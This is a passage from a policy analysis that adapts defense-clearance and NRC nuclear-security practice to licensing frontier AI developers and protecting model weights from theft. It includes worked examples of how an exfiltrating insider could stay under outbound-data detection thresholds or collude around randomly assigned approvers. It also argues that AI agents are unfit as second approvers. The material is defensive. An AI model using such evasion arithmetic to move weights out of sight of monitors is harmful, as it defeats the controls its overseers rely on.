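If a foreign government's investment fund bought 4% of a frontier developer without getting a board seat, the defense rules would probably require only a board resolution. If the fund also got a seat, the developer would need a security committee and an outside director with a clearance. Few developers would find either requirement a serious burden.

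However, shares are a poor measure of influence over a company that constantly needs capital. The same fund might have promised to pay for the developer's next data center, and it could threaten to withdraw the money unless the fund's engineers got a closer look at the model. Under the manual, DCSA can address influence without ownership by requiring a company to change a loan agreement, reduce its foreign income or show that it could survive without foreign money.

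These remedies would need some adjustment for AI. A defense contractor can often manage with little foreign income because its main customer is the US government, but an AI developer sells the same service worldwide. An agency should focus less on the developer's total foreign income and more on whether losing any single foreign investor, lender or customer could cripple it.

The ownership agreements address only what a foreign interest can obtain through its legitimate position in the business. They would not stop an intelligence service from hacking the developer or bribing one of its engineers, and a developer with no foreign investors could still have terrible security. A license would need both the agreements and the technical controls.

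The manual requires a cleared company to be located in the United States or its territories. If a license applied the same rule to weights, a developer could not run its model on servers in Europe or the Gulf. That may be the right result for the most dangerous models, because a foreign government can order the staff of a local data center to open the machines, and a resolution by the developer's board would not prevent this. For less dangerous models, the agency could allow copies abroad if the decryption keys worked only on approved hardware and the developer could withhold them.

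The manual's treatment of subcontractors offers a way to decide which companies that host model weights need a clearance. It defines access as the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information, and it counts a lease as a subcontract only if the lease involves such access. By that test, a cloud company needs a clearance if its administrators could read the weights from server memory, while a landlord who supplies only a locked building and electricity does not.

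Confidential computing could keep administrators out, but it is weakest against someone who can physically open the machine, as a cloud provider can. An agency should therefore assume that any host with physical control of running machines has access to the weights. A developer responsible for its hosts would also have to report who owned each one and apply the same remedies to any foreign influence over them.

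The defense rules' restriction on shared premises covers only a company's own foreign parent and affiliates, so it would not apply to an unrelated foreign landlord. An AI rule would have to cover such landlords expressly.

### Inspections and ratings

Each cleared company must inspect itself at least once a year, write a formal report, and keep the report for DCSA. The senior management official certifies in writing that the inspection took place and that the company has corrected the problems it found.

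DCSA conducts its own security reviews. Defense Department guidance generally calls for one every 12 months at facilities that hold classified material or operate under a foreign-influence agreement, and every 18 months elsewhere. DCSA usually gives notice but can arrive unannounced, and it can examine any area the company controls. One inspector can review a small office with no classified material in a day, while a large site requires a team that includes computer specialists.

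The inspectors then rate the facility superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. An unsatisfactory rating leads to a compliance review within 30 days, and a marginal rating leads to one within 120 days. A facility needs at least two consecutive superior ratings before an inspector can nominate it for DCSA's annual award, which 15 facilities received in 2025.

In fiscal year 2025, DCSA completed 4,634 reviews and recorded 815 security violations, which are breaches of the rules that could expose classified information. Contractors reported most of these themselves, and most involved classified information on an unclassified computer system. DCSA and the contractors had closed 576 of the violations by September 2025, after an average of 67 days. There were also 1,032 open vulnerabilities, or weaknesses that someone could exploit.

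About 71% of the open vulnerabilities concerned procedures, training, records of who may see what, and reporting. Only 11% concerned the security of information systems, partly because many facilities have no classified computers. The figures still suggest that an AI agency couldn't simply use DCSA's inspectors and checklists, because its inspectors would spend most of their time on servers, software and outgoing data.

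### Too few inspectors

The main weakness of the defense system is that many required reviews don't happen. In fiscal year 2023, 9,611 facilities were due for a review and DCSA completed 3,618, or 38%. By 2025 it was completing about 1,000 more a year. If the number due was about the same, it was still missing more than half.

DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities. Self-inspections don't make up for late reviews. In six of GAO's 12 focus groups with DCSA regional staff, participants described incomplete self-inspections as a sign of trouble. Some said that companies had "pencil whipped" the forms, meaning they filled them in without really checking. Six groups also reported that many insider-threat programs were ineffective, including one at a five-person company that consisted of the employees looking at each other.

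To relieve its regional offices, DCSA moved oversight of about 5,000 lower-risk facilities to a center that works mostly by remote monitoring. In June 2025 the center had 11 government employees and 47 contractors. Regional office staff criticized the center in all 12 focus groups, and in eight they said that inspectors needed to visit sites in person to find violations. These staff might be expected to favor more regional staffing, but their account is consistent with DCSA's own figures on late reviews.

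The shortage has lasted because the officials who control the budget have not fixed it. In 2023, DCSA's preferred option was to add 436 inspectors, computer specialists and field managers. Pentagon officials said in September 2025 that they had not adopted any of DCSA's options, citing a lack of supporting data and requirements. DCSA gained 76 industrial security staff in 2025, but more than half went to headquarters. Over the previous several years, it had spent roughly ten times as much on vetting individuals as on overseeing companies.

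According to GAO, all four recommendations in the April report were still open as of August 2026, when the Defense Department submitted plans for carrying them out. One planned step is to revise how often DCSA must review each facility. This could direct inspectors to the riskiest companies, but it could also raise the completion rate just by requiring fewer reviews.

An AI agency would have a much easier task because it would oversee perhaps a dozen developers. DCSA's $163 million budget for industrial security in 2025 came to about $13,000 per facility. The same sum would provide more than $13 million for each of a dozen developers, enough to keep inspectors at every company all year. But Congress might not fund this, even for so few licensees. A statute could protect the inspections by funding them through license fees and by making a license lapse if the agency didn't complete a review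 on time. Because a lapse would punish developers for the agency's delays, the agency would need the power to grant short extensions.

### Losing a clearance

DCSA can invalidate a clearance when a company breaks the rules or its circumstances change in a way that puts classified information at risk. The company then can't bid on or win new classified contracts, but it can continue existing ones if the agency it works for agrees. It gets a chance to fix the problem. If it doesn't, DCSA can revoke the clearance, and the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

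Invalidation gives DCSA an option between issuing a warning and stopping the work. It is effective because a company that depends on classified contracts starts losing future business on the first day. An AI license could work similarly. A developer with an invalidated license could keep serving its existing models but could not start a large training run or release a new model until it fixed its security. Since developers compete to have the best model, even a two-month delay would be expensive.

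The defense version has a flaw that an AI agency should avoid. While the company continues its existing work, the classified material stays behind defenses that DCSA has just found inadequate. If an inspector found that intruders could reach a developer's weights, a ban on new models would not protect those weights. The agency would also need the power to make the developer take the exposed copies offline or move them to a safer site, even if that interrupted the service.

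In defense contracting, the agency that decides whether existing work may continue is also the customer. It may badly want the missile or the software, which would give it a reason to approve. An AI regulator would be more independent, unless the military had come to rely on the developer's model.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The government can impose strict rules on classified information because it owns or controls that information, and a company that dislikes the rules can turn down the work. Model weights are private property, and a developer earns revenue by running them for customers. A contractor that loses its clearance returns the government's secrets, but a developer that lost its license would still have weights worth billions of dollars, and its security would be no better than before. A statute would therefore have to specify whether the developer must delete the weights,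 store them offline or transfer them to a party the agency trusts. A developer would probably challenge any of these orders in court, and its objection would be stronger than a contractor's because it owns the weights.

The strictest defense rules are hard to apply to a model in daily commercial use. A company can lock a classified document in an approved container and show it only to the few employees who need it, but a popular model has to run around the clock on many machines, and engineers need access to update and repair those machines.

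The sponsorship rule would not carry over to AI licensing. DCSA considers a company for clearance only if the government needs it to have access to classified information, which limits the number of places where a secret can leak. A frontier developer can decide to build a dangerous model whether or not any agency needs it. An AI statute would therefore need its own trigger, such as a plan to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and would have to require the developer to apply. It would also have to cover developers that want nothing to do with the government, whereas a defense company can avoid the clearance system by selling only unclassified products.

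Some AI developers may hold facility clearances because they do classified work for the government. A clearance would be weak evidence of how well they protect their commercial models, since a company can separate the unit that does classified work from the rest of its business. A licensing agency should not accept a clearance in place of its own inspection. It could still save time by reusing the vetting of senior managers and the review of foreign ownership. Under the manual, agencies are already supposed to avoid repeating one another's facility clearance decisions.

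## How nuclear material is graded and guarded

In one respect, a nuclear license is a better guide to AI licensing than a facility clearance. A cleared contractor guards the government's secrets, but a nuclear company guards its own commercial plant, which it can't legally operate without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC requires stronger defenses where a thief or saboteur could do more harm.

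### Grading by the gram

The worst thing a thief could do with nuclear material is build a bomb. Three materials count as strategic special nuclear material because they suit that purpose: plutonium, uranium-233, and the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which is under 1% in natural uranium.) The NRC combines them in one formula:

formula grams = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

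A total of 5,000 or more is a "formula quantity" and falls in Category I, the top grade. Plutonium and uranium-233 count for more because it takes less of either to make a bomb. Two kilograms of plutonium is exactly a formula quantity.

| Material | Calculation | Category I? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg of plutonium | 2.5 × 2,000 = 5,000 | Yes |
| 1.9 kg of plutonium | 2.5 × 1,900 = 4,750 | No |
| 1 kg of plutonium and 2.5 kg of uranium-235 | 2,500 + 2.5 × 1,000 = 5,000 | Yes |
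| 4.9 kg of uranium-235 | 4,900 | No |

Category II begins above 1,000 grams of uranium-235 at the same enrichment, and Category III covers smaller or less enriched amounts. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor is enriched to only about 5%, so even tons of it don't count toward the formula.

Only two fuel plants under NRC oversight are in Category I, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025. BWX Technologies runs one in Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services runs the other in Tennessee. Unlike power reactors, which must guard only against sabotage, both plants must also guard against theft.

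The NRC bases its security rules on the form and radioactivity of nuclear material as well as its quantity. Some research reactors have held Category I quantities without having to defend against the attacker that the NRC specifies for fuel plants. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that most of these reactors have little material, in a form that is hard to handle or disperse. Some of the remaining rules also don't apply to highly enriched uranium that is hard to separate and gives off more than 100 rems an hour at three feet, because the radiation would deter a thief.

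### The official attacker

The design basis threat describes the attacker that a licensee must be able to defeat. According to the NRC, it has been in the regulations since 1979. The agency's commissioners adopt it after public comment, and its staff review it regularly with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. After September 11, 2001, the staff estimated the size of the attacking force by analyzing hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including a few unusually large ones.

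The public text on theft, in the eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed. They may attack in one or more groups, through one or more entrances. They have automatic weapons, explosives, and vehicles for land and water, and they may have help from insiders who disable alarms or join the fighting. The text also lists vehicle bombs, an "internal threat" and "a cyber attack", but it doesn't elaborate on the last two, which would make up most of the threat to an AI developer.

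The number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bombs are in separate documents that the NRC shows only to people with clearance and a need to know. The NRC can update these documents without amending the regulation, as long as the changes fit the regulation's text. During the 2007 rulemaking, some commenters called this secret lawmaking, and the industry wanted the documents made part of the rule so that it would have a say in changes.

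The NRC answered that the documents are only guidance and that the public text contains every legal requirement. This is only partly convincing, because a plant manager deciding how many guards to hire needs to know how many attackers to expect, and that number is in the restricted documents.

An AI agency should still copy the two-layer arrangement. The public rule could name a class of attacker, such as RAND's OC4 (a standard operation by a leading intelligence service), and a restricted annex could list the techniques such services now use. The agency could then update the annex within weeks of learning of a new technique. The statute could limit the secrecy by requiring the agency to publish the attacker's approximate budget and team size, as RAND did. These figures would reveal little about any developer's defenses.

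The NRC also refused to define a separate threat for each site. Comparable plants must plan for the same hypothetical attacker, but each designs its own defense. A similar rule for AI licenses would prevent a developer from arguing that its model needs less protection because no foreign government has shown interest in the company.

### Where the company's duty ends

The NRC's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* exempts a company applying to build or run a reactor from having to protect it against attacks by the country's enemies, including foreign governments. This looks like a clear precedent against requiring an AI company to defeat a foreign intelligence service.

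The precedent is weaker than it looks. As written, the exemption covers reactors and production plants, not the two fuel plants where theft is a concern. It also doesn't excuse a reactor from stopping an attacker just because a foreign government sent him. The NRC explained in 2007 that it defines the design basis threat by what attackers can do, regardless of their nationality or sponsors. A company must defend only against what a private security force can reasonably be expected to handle, and the NRC said that limit could rise as private forces improve.

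Air attack shows how the NRC applies this test. About 820 of the 919 comments on the 2007 rule supported barriers against aircraft, such as a shield of steel beams around each plant. The NRC declined to add air attack to the design basis threat because actively stopping a plane would take weapons that belong to the military. It left that job to the government but ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage from a crash, so that a fire would not become a meltdown.

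Nuclear law would let a regulator require a company to defeat an attack of a specified strength, whoever is behind it, but the NRC hasn't set that strength at the level of a major state. Its 2026 proposal to revise the security rules, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, describes the design basis threat as focused on non-state actors. Nuclear licensees therefore provide no example of a company that already meets the standard AI developers would face.

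There are good reasons to ask more of an AI developer. A foreign military attack on an American reactor would be an act of war, and the armed forces would respond. Foreign intelligence services routinely spy on companies without starting a war, and the military does not guard developers' servers. Copying the nuclear exemption would therefore excuse developers from defending against the attackers who most want the weights.

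The defenses differ too. A power company can't own anti-aircraft missiles, but an AI company can lawfully isolate its network, limit outgoing data and keep phones out of the server room. It can't read a foreign service's communications, arrest its agents or threaten its government. A reasonable division would make the developer responsible for stopping standard state operations, roughly SL4, and the government jointly responsible for stopping top-priority ones. RAND judged that reaching SL5 would take help from national security agencies. The developer would still have a duty to limit damage, as a reactor operator does, such as by noticing a theft quickly and cutting the connection before the whole file has been copied out.

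### Mock attacks

The NRC tests each power reactor site and Category I plant every three years with a mock attack, called a force-on-force exercise. Inspectors first walk the site, study the guards' positions and work through attack scenarios on a model of the plant. With help from active-duty members of U.S. Special Operations Command, they then design attacks aimed at the weaknesses they found.

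A mock adversary force carries out these attacks with simulated weapons and explosives. At a reactor, it tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the core or the spent fuel pool. At a fuel plant, it may also try to steal material. The company keeps its normal guards on duty during the exercise and uses a second team to fight the mock attackers.

The NRC planned 36 exercises in 2025 and canceled three because of bad weather and a government shutdown. Of the 33 that went ahead, it rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. "Marginal" means the guards saved the plant but let the attackers disable some of the equipment they targeted. "Ineffective" means the company didn't show that it could carry out its defense plan. The NRC rated eight exercises ineffective from 2018 to 2025, and never more than two in one year.

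These results are only partly reassuring. The company knows the exercise is coming, so it tests guards who are rested and alert, which they may not be on an ordinary night. The NRC also rated all eight ineffective exercises as findings of "very low" security significance. That is hard to understand, because the plan is meant to defeat the kind of attacker simulated in the exercises. Outsiders can't check the rating because the details are secret.

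The NRC made 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, and 41 of them came from cybersecurity inspections. It expects that number to fall as the plants' cybersecurity programs mature. An AI agency should not expect nuclear-style oversight to work as well for computer security as it does for physical security.

Mock attacks would still be useful at AI developers. They would be more realistic in one way, because a hired hacker can break into a real server and try to steal a dummy file, while mock attackers at a nuclear site can't fire real bullets at the guards. The nuclear program's best idea is to have the regulator design the attack with help from people who carry out such attacks professionally, which for AI could mean government hackers. But a three-year cycle would be much too slow, because a developer may rebuild much of its network in that time.

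### Looser rules

The NRC is now relaxing this system. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, told the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules. After the 2026–2028 cycle of mock attacks, the NRC plans to stop running the exercises and instead observe a single exercise that each company conducts. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticized the decision, noting that Congress required the inspections after September 11.

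In June 2026 the NRC also proposed changes to its physical security rules, which would:

- replace "high assurance" of protection with "reasonable assurance", which the NRC considers equivalent;
- drop the minimum of ten armed responders at a reactor;
- let reactors rely on police or other outside forces, with the NRC's prior approval if they have no armed responders of their own;
- cut tactical drills at reactors from four a year to two;
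- cut security exercises at Category I plants from four a year to at most three.

The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and worker fatigue, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the package would let owners dramatically weaken their defenses. The changes were not yet final in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

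One part of the proposal deserves copying. A reactor would be exempt from most physical security rules if the company could show that the official attacker couldn't cause a serious release of radiation, even with no guards or operators to stop him. This would reward companies for making the plant itself safer. An AI agency could similarly excuse a developer from some rules if its hardware prevented anyone from copying the weights out quickly, whatever an intruder did to the software.

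An AI agency needs the power to update its rules because attackers improve, but a future administration could use the same power to weaken those rules. A statute could let the agency raise the standard on its own but require it to notify Congress, with reasons, several months before lowering it. The statute could also set a minimum frequency for mock attacks and require the agency to run them itself.

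### The break-in at Y-12

On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee. They reached the building that stores much of the country's weapons-grade uranium and painted slogans, splashed blood and hammered on its outside wall, but didn't get inside.

Y-12 belongs to the Department of Energy, so the NRC doesn't license it. It had most of what strict rules would require, though, including sensors, cameras, armed guards and a new storage building that cost more than half a billion dollars. The department's inspector general found that the sensors detected the intruders. But the guards were used to frequent false alarms, and a camera that should have helped them check had been broken for about six months. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.

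The same thing could easily happen at an AI developer, where security staff may see thousands of automated alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless. A checklist would accurately record that the developer monitors outgoing data, but staff might still fail to act on the one alert that mattered.

Nuclear power plants report one security statistic to the NRC every quarter, the availability of their intrusion detection systems. An AI agency could ask for the same figure for the systems that monitor access to the weights. That figure would have helped with a problem like the broken camera at Y-12 but not with the guards' response, since the sensors there had worked. To test the response, the agency would have to set off a realistic alarm without warning the security team and measure how long someone takes to investigate.

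### Accounting for something a thief can copy

Guards and alarms are meant to stop a theft in progress, and material accounting can reveal one they missed. The company adds what it received to what it had at the start of the period, subtracts what it shipped, and compares the result with what it measures at the end. The gap is seldom zero, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the equipment, so the company has to decide when a gap is too big for these causes to explain.

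Part 74 of the NRC's regulations, on the eCFR, requires anyone holding a gram or more to keep basic records. For certain research operations at plants with formula quantities, another eCFR provision requires a material balance for each batch or every month, whichever comes sooner. The company must investigate a gap of more than 200 grams of plutonium if it also exceeds three times the standard error, a measure of how far off the estimate is likely to be. With a standard error of 80 grams, a gap of 250 grams would require an investigation because it exceeds both 200 and 240 grams.

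A thief could take 190 grams of plutonium a month and never trigger this test. The same provision therefore requires the company to investigate if the gaps over an inventory period add up to more than three formula kilograms, or 1.2 kilograms of plutonium. If the period lasted long enough, the thief would pass that total in the seventh month, still well short of the two-kilogram threshold for Category I.

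This method doesn't work for files, because copying the weights removes nothing and the inventory still balances. The accounting has to record every copy, every time a decryption key leaves its hardware device, and every time a person or program reads the file. The records must be on a system that an intruder with control of the servers can't alter.

However, a developer can balance its outgoing data much like plutonium, by subtracting the bytes in its model's answers from the bytes leaving its network. A service that generates a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out about 346 gigabytes of answers a day. If the standard error were 1% of that, or about 3.5 gigabytes, a thief taking 10 gigabytes a day would stay just under a limit of three standard errors, 10.4 gigabytes, and could have a 500-gigabyte copy of the model in 50 days.

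Adding up the daily gaps would catch him much sooner. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, so the limit grows only with the square root of the number of days. After four days he would have taken 40 gigabytes, but the limit would be only about 21. This method would miss a thief who disguised the weights as answers or carried them out on a drive, because neither would leave a gap.

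### No grams for a model

Nuclear categories work because inspectors can weigh plutonium and because physics determines what it can do, so two kilograms are as useful for a bomb today as they were in 1979. A model's danger changes even when its file doesn't, because users find better prompts, programmers build tools for it, and free models come to match its abilities.

The amount of computation is AI's closest equivalent to the weight of nuclear material, but it is a poor measure of danger. Tests of dangerous abilities come closer to measuring the harm a thief could do, but experts haven't agreed on a scale, and no formula converts biological and cyber abilities into a common unit the way the factor of 2.5 does for plutonium and uranium.

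Nuclear material also adds up in a way that models don't. A thief who steals one kilogram of plutonium from each of two sites has a formula quantity, but two stolen mediocre models don't make an excellent one. An agency would therefore have to grade a developer by the most dangerous model it holds, not by the total of its models.

The agency could still use a similarly small number of categories, as long as it treated each grade as temporary. It could retest every protected model twice a year and after any major improvement in the tools built around it. Between tests, a developer would keep the stricter grade. It would be harder for the agency to rely on scarcity. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant, so guarding the few places that have it can keep it out of most hands for decades. Guarding a model works for much less time, because a rival with enough chips can train its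 own equivalent.

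## Vetting people and requiring two of them for access

Fences and guards do little to stop an employee with a valid badge, such as an engineer at an AI developer whose job includes moving the weights. Nuclear regulators check people before and after giving them access, and don't let anyone do the most dangerous tasks alone. The ban on acting alone is more useful for AI developers, because there is little evidence that vetting can identify people who will later betray their employer.

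### How nuclear plants decide whom to trust

Plants with formula quantities of bomb-usable material follow Part 11 of the NRC's regulations (eCFR, *Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access*). Part 11 sorts jobs by what the person doing them could steal or sabotage. Employees need the higher authorization, NRC-U, if they could steal or sabotage material alone, by ordering or coercing others, or with help from someone who lacks NRC-U. No employee or pair of employees should therefore be able to steal material unless at least one of them has passed the deeper investigation that NRC-U requires.

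All guards, everyone with unescorted access to the material, and managers who can change security procedures need NRC-U authorization. Anyone else who enters the protected area unescorted needs the lower authorization, NRC-R. The federal government does the background investigations, and plants must renew NRC-U every five years and NRC-R every ten.

Power reactors, where the concern is sabotage, do most of the vetting themselves. The eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* describes the process:

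1. The applicant consents in writing, and the company verifies their identity and, for foreign nationals, their immigration status.
2. The company checks three years of employment history, along with credit, references and any criminal record.
3. The applicant takes a standard psychological test. Anyone with a worrying score or a critical job also has a clinical interview.
4. A reviewing official weighs the results and grants or refuses access.
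5. Once inside, employees must report their own arrests and any troubling behavior by colleagues, and a supervisor reviews them every year.
6. The company repeats the criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for critical jobs, which include network administrators.

Each vital area of the plant has a list of people who still need to enter it, and a manager must re-approve the list at least every 31 days. The rules also cover anyone who could affect the plant's safety or security electronically, even from another site. Much of this would therefore fit an AI developer with few changes.

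Fitness-for-duty rules add random drug and alcohol tests and limits on working hours. The annual random testing rate is 50%. In June 2026, the NRC proposed cutting it to 25% for most plant employees, but not for guards or reactor operators. Attempts to cheat account for 25 to 30% of each year's drug-testing violations. Most involve a fake sample, such as synthetic urine, which people can submit because they normally give the sample in private. The NRC wants to let plants use mouth swabs in all cases, since a tester can watch someone take one.

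An AI license could probably leave out drug testing. An impaired reactor operator can cause an accident within minutes, but drug testing wouldn't catch the most likely model thief, who is sober and patient.

The Department of Energy has stricter rules for people who work with nuclear weapons or Category I material. Under the eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*, they need a clearance equivalent to Top Secret. Every year they go through a supervisor's review, a medical assessment with a psychologist's interview, a management evaluation and a security review. Some may also have to take a polygraph. They must report any condition that requires medication or treatment. Officials resolve any doubt about a person in favor of national security.

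Before adding a job to this program, a manager must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the addition unnecessary, and must adopt them if practicable. This rule is worth applying to AI developers, who could change their systems so that an engineer can't copy the weights. That is more reliable than having a psychologist judge whether the engineer would copy them.

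### Two people present or two approvals

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon. At least two authorized people must be present, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Two locks on a vault can enforce the rule if no one person knows both combinations. The US government protects its top-level cryptographic keys in much the same way.

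Software companies usually mean something weaker by a two-person rule. One employee files a request and another approves it, perhaps from home and hours before anything happens. The approver sees only the request. If an engineer gets approval to copy the weights to a test server and then changes the destination, a second person in the room might notice, but a remote approver would not.

Having two people present is expensive and tedious, and it doesn't help if the second person can't understand the commands. A second person's approval can provide much of the same protection if it is limited to one file, one destination, one program and one period of time, and if the hardware holding the decryption key blocks any other use of it. Two people should still be present for rare physical jobs, such as opening a server that holds weights or creating the master encryption keys.

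The National Security Agency's experience shows how hard such a rule is to put into practice. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator, leaked many classified files. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, then announced that administrators could access or move key information only with another administrator present. According to a news item on LXer, the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

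The NSA planned 40 measures against insiders. The Pentagon's inspector general audited seven of them and reported in 2016 that the agency had fully or partly implemented four, according to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017). The agency had introduced two-person controls at data centers but left some server racks unsecured. It also hadn't fully installed software to monitor the users with the most access. The inspector general concluded that the effort "did not fully meet the intent of decreasing the risk of insider threats", as quoted in Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*.

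Defense One (2019) reported that six years after Snowden's leak, a watchdog was still finding data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls. These audits show that an organization with a strong culture of secrecy, plenty of money and an embarrassing leak to learn from can announce the rule and still not have it working years later, though they don't show that the rule fails once it is in place. An AI developer has far fewer sites to change, but an agency shouldn't accept a written policy as proof that the rule is being followed.

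### Roles and permissions for model weights

A licensing agency could start with the question in Part 11 of which jobs would let someone copy or alter the weights, either alone or with help from a colleague who hasn't passed the same vetting. The answer would include people who don't have permission to read the file. Someone who writes the access software could add a way around it, a technician could remove a drive, and a manager could order an exception. The license could require the developer to assign each of these people a named role with limited powers.

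| Role | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Run and fine-tune the model through a restricted interface | Read or copy the weight file |
| Operator | Request a copy to an approved server | Choose who approves it |
| Approver | Approve or refuse a copy | Change the request |
| Author of access software | Write and test changes | Put them into use |
| Reviewer of access software | Approve other people's changes | Approve their own |
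| Monitor | Read access logs and suspend accounts | Alter the logs or reach the weights |

Permission to access the weights should expire automatically. The developer could re-approve its list of role holders every 31 days, as nuclear power plants do, but grant access only for a particular job. An engineer repairing a server might get four hours of access. A stolen password would also be less useful, because most accounts would have no access to the weights most of the time.

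Two authorized people would have to approve any copy of the weights. The operator who requests the copy could count as one of them, but the system would choose the other. The two should not report to the same manager, who could pressure both.

A popular service copies weights onto new machines all day, so nobody could approve each copy separately. The two people would instead approve the program that makes the copies and its list of permitted destinations. Whoever can change that program can send the weights anywhere, so nobody may approve their own change to it. The system should also run only the approved version.

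Developers will want an override for emergencies, such as a data center failing overnight. The override could let one person restart copying to servers already on the list, but not add a new destination.

### How much a second person helps

Suppose that one person in 1,000 is disloyal, and that each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's. In a group of *n* people, where *p* is the chance that any one of them is disloyal:

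- P(at least one disloyal) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*
- P(at least two disloyal) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

| Group | Share who are disloyal | At least one | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people | 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 9% |
| 50 people | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 50 people | 1 in 100 | 39% | 9% |

If any of 500 employees can copy the weights alone, there is a 39% chance that at least one would be willing to steal them. Cutting the group to 50 and requiring two people for access reduces the chance that the group contains two people willing to steal the weights to 0.1%. Either measure alone reduces the risk less, to 9% if a second person is required and to 4.9% if the group is cut to 50.

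Nobody knows the real share of disloyal employees, and it is probably higher among people with access because spies target them. The last row of the table shows that if the share is one in 100 in the smaller group, that group is as likely to include a disloyal employee as the original 500.

The assumption of independence understates the risk even more. A disloyal employee can recruit a friend, a foreign intelligence service can approach several members of a team, and a bitter dispute at the company can turn many people against it at once. If a lone traitor in the group of 50 had a 10% chance of recruiting a colleague, the chance of at least two traitors would rise from 0.1% to about 0.6%. A traitor may not even need an accomplice if they can steal a colleague's login or persuade an honest approver that the copy is routine.

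Choosing the approver at random makes collusion harder. If two of 500 people are conspiring, each request from one has a 1 in 499 chance of going to the other. But over 100 requests, the chance of this happening at least once is about 18%. The developer should therefore investigate refused requests, and the system should fix the details of a request before it chooses the approver. Otherwise a thief could file ordinary requests and change one after the system chose the accomplice to approve it.

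The need for independence is also why an AI agent should not count as the second person. Developers increasingly give agents permission to run programs and manage servers, but they cannot vet an agent with a background check. Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and one misleading document could fool both. Each agent should have its own account, with permissions as narrow and brief as its task allows, and two people should still approve any copy of the weights it requests. Employees should not be able to approve their own requests through agents they direct.

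### The theft of Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best-documented insider case at an AI company. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said the thefts began three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

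Ding took more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The pages covered the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large models. In 2023 he founded a company in China that proposed to train such models.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer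 sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

The August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This isn't reassuring, because the copying still continued for almost a year at one of the world's largest technology companies. The sentence was also short for a crime that carries up to ten years per count, so a license shouldn't rely much on criminal law to deter insiders.

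Requiring two approvals to copy weights would not have stopped Ding, who took documents rather than weights. An alarm on large uploads to personal accounts might have. Catching such uploads is the job of an insider-threat program, which combines what the security team, managers and the personnel department know about people with access. RAND's SL3 and the defense clearance rules both call for one.

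The LLaMA leak and the contractors' use of Mythos Preview both involved people outside the company who had some legitimate access. A license that required vetting only for the developer's own employees would miss them. The NRC reports that contractors at nuclear plants fail drug and alcohol tests two to three times as often as employees. These tests don't directly measure the risk of theft, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a contractor's workforce resembles the company's own.

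### Whether vetting predicts betrayal

A background check in May 2019 could hardly have uncovered a theft that began in 2022. Snowden had passed the government's vetting and held a Top Secret clearance. These two cases don't prove that vetting is useless, since nobody can count the would-be thieves it deterred or turned away. But it is also hard to show that vetting works, because employers never learn what rejected applicants would have done with access, and betrayal is too rare for any one company to compare the employees who betrayed it with those who didn't.

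The official documents mostly explain what vetting is supposed to do. According to an NRC review plan, background investigations look for past actions that indicate whether someone is trustworthy now, while colleagues watch for changes in behavior that could lead to harm. The agency also has about 35 years of drug and alcohol testing data, but those data don't show who steals.

The NRC's June proposal would drop repeat credit checks. The agency says that, in its experience, these checks add little value, and that updated criminal records and observation at work reveal problems more effectively. It was under orders to cut costs at the time, so the finding deserves some caution. But the finding is consistent with Ding's case, in which the important change came after he was hired.

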